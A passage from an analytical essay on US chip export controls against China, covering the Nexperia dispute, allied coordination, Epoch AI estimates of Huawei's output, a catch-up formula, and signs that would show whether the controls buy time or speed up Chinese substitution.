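The United States blacklisted Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, in December 2024, and in September 2025 it extended its restrictions to subsidiaries, which covered Nexperia. The Dutch government used Cold War emergency powers to take control of the company's Dutch operations, and in early October it suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips. More than 70% of the chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging, and carmakers could not simply switch to others that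 had not met the same safety standards. By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen warned that factories might close.

China eased the ban after the Trump–Xi truce, and the Dutch government later reversed its decision to take control of Nexperia. European carmakers could not work around the shortage until January 2026. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but Tan cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that it might be exempted from the American restrictions if it removed Zhang.

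The Nexperia dispute matters to an AI coalition even though the company's chips go into airbags and lights. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines used to produce advanced AI chips, and Dutch ministers now have a recent example of how an American rule can harm their neighbours' industries. Counting China's AI chips would not measure that loss of goodwill.

Tan proposes that the allies answer such pressure together. If China cut off one member, all of them would restrict goods China needs, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. The threat might work, because Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption of the chip supply chain. But that estimate covers whole economies, and a carmaker that runs out of a part within weeks cannot wait for China to feel the effect. Members would also be reluctant to join a trade fight over a rule Washington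 wrote without them. Tan also suggests that the United States consult its allies before changing its rules, which would be easier to agree on and would probably have prevented some of the damage in 2025.

### The case that the controls buy time

Supporters of the controls can point to the gap in production between Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Even an implausibly large smuggling operation, bringing in ten times as much HBM as Huawei could get at home, would raise Huawei's 2028 output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

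Without the controls, China could have bought enough chips to close much of this gap. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. This agrees reasonably well with Epoch AI's estimates. But the Council's claim that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027 conflicts with them. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

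Any time the controls gain is valuable only if someone uses it. In the spring and summer of 2026, Anthropic's Glasswing partners used Mythos to repair their software before Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could complete the simulated network attack. Those few months were enough to do some good. It is unclear how many of them the chip controls provided, since Moonshot AI might have been behind for other reasons.

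### The case that the controls speed up substitution

Lind and Mastanduno argued from the history of COCOM that a determined target gets the technology anyway. Critics of the chip controls add that a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to build an industry they would otherwise have neglected. Xu says that China cannot accept others deciding whether to sell it chips and should aim for complete self-sufficiency. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It has also brought forward its next training chip by nine months.

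The change in software may last longest. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to it. It has since published tools that let programmers use the same code on Nvidia and Huawei chips. As more developers use Ascend chips, they find faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the chips more attractive to other developers. Nvidia told investors in August that its exclusion from China was helping rivals win customers and developers. Nvidia would like the controls lifted, but it also has legal reasons not to mislead its investors.

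China's own policy weakens this argument. The Chinese government told the country's largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips, and when the United States allowed small sales of the H200 in 2026, Nvidia could not sell all the chips it had permission to ship. If the Chinese government wants domestic chips regardless of US policy, lifting the controls would not stop substitution, and supporters can argue that the controls cause little of it. Critics can reply that China adopted this policy because the controls had shown how dangerous its dependence on American chips was, and that it is now too late to undo the effect.

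### How much faster substitution would have to be

The two cases are compatible, because a ban can reduce China's compute now and increase it later. Suppose the controls initially cut China's compute to 1/k of what it would otherwise have had, but raise its yearly growth factor from g₀ to g₁. China then catches up with where it would have been after

T = ln(k) / ln(g₁/g₀)

years. If the controls cut China's compute to a third and raise growth from 2.5 to 3 times a year, T is about six years. If they raise growth to 4 times a year, T is only 2.3 years. Before that date the controls have left China with less compute, and afterwards they have left it with more.

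Epoch AI projects that Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese memory, and could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030 in the optimistic case. To reach that, output would have to multiply by 3.5 to 4.2 each year. A coalition that thinks the next three years will matter most should therefore value the controls much more than one that expects a contest lasting decades. Nobody knows how much of the later growth the controls would have caused, since Chinese memory makers would probably have expanded anyway.

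The first of several events that could make the answer clearer in the next two years is the end of Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory. If Huawei's output stalls in 2027, the restriction on foreign memory is holding it back. If CXMT fills the gap sooner than Epoch AI expects, China is replacing foreign memory faster than supporters of the controls believe. Smuggled memory would also keep output high, so analysts would need to take new Ascend chips apart to rule it out.

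Developers' choice of chips will be a better test of the controls than Huawei's sales figures. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. If they began to prefer Huawei's Ascend chips for training even where both were available at similar prices, easing the controls would no longer win many of them back to Nvidia. Chinese companies that rent computing power in Southeast Asia are useful to watch because Beijing has less control over which chips they use there.

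For chipmaking tools, the most useful figure would be the domestic share of sales for each type of machine. The overall share, now over a quarter, combines restricted and unrestricted machines. If the domestic share has risen much faster for restricted machines than for similar unrestricted ones, the controls probably sped up substitution. If it has risen equally for both, Chinese industrial policy is the more likely cause. Customs agencies and toolmakers already hold most of the data for this comparison, and the coalition could publish it without revealing anything about individual customers.
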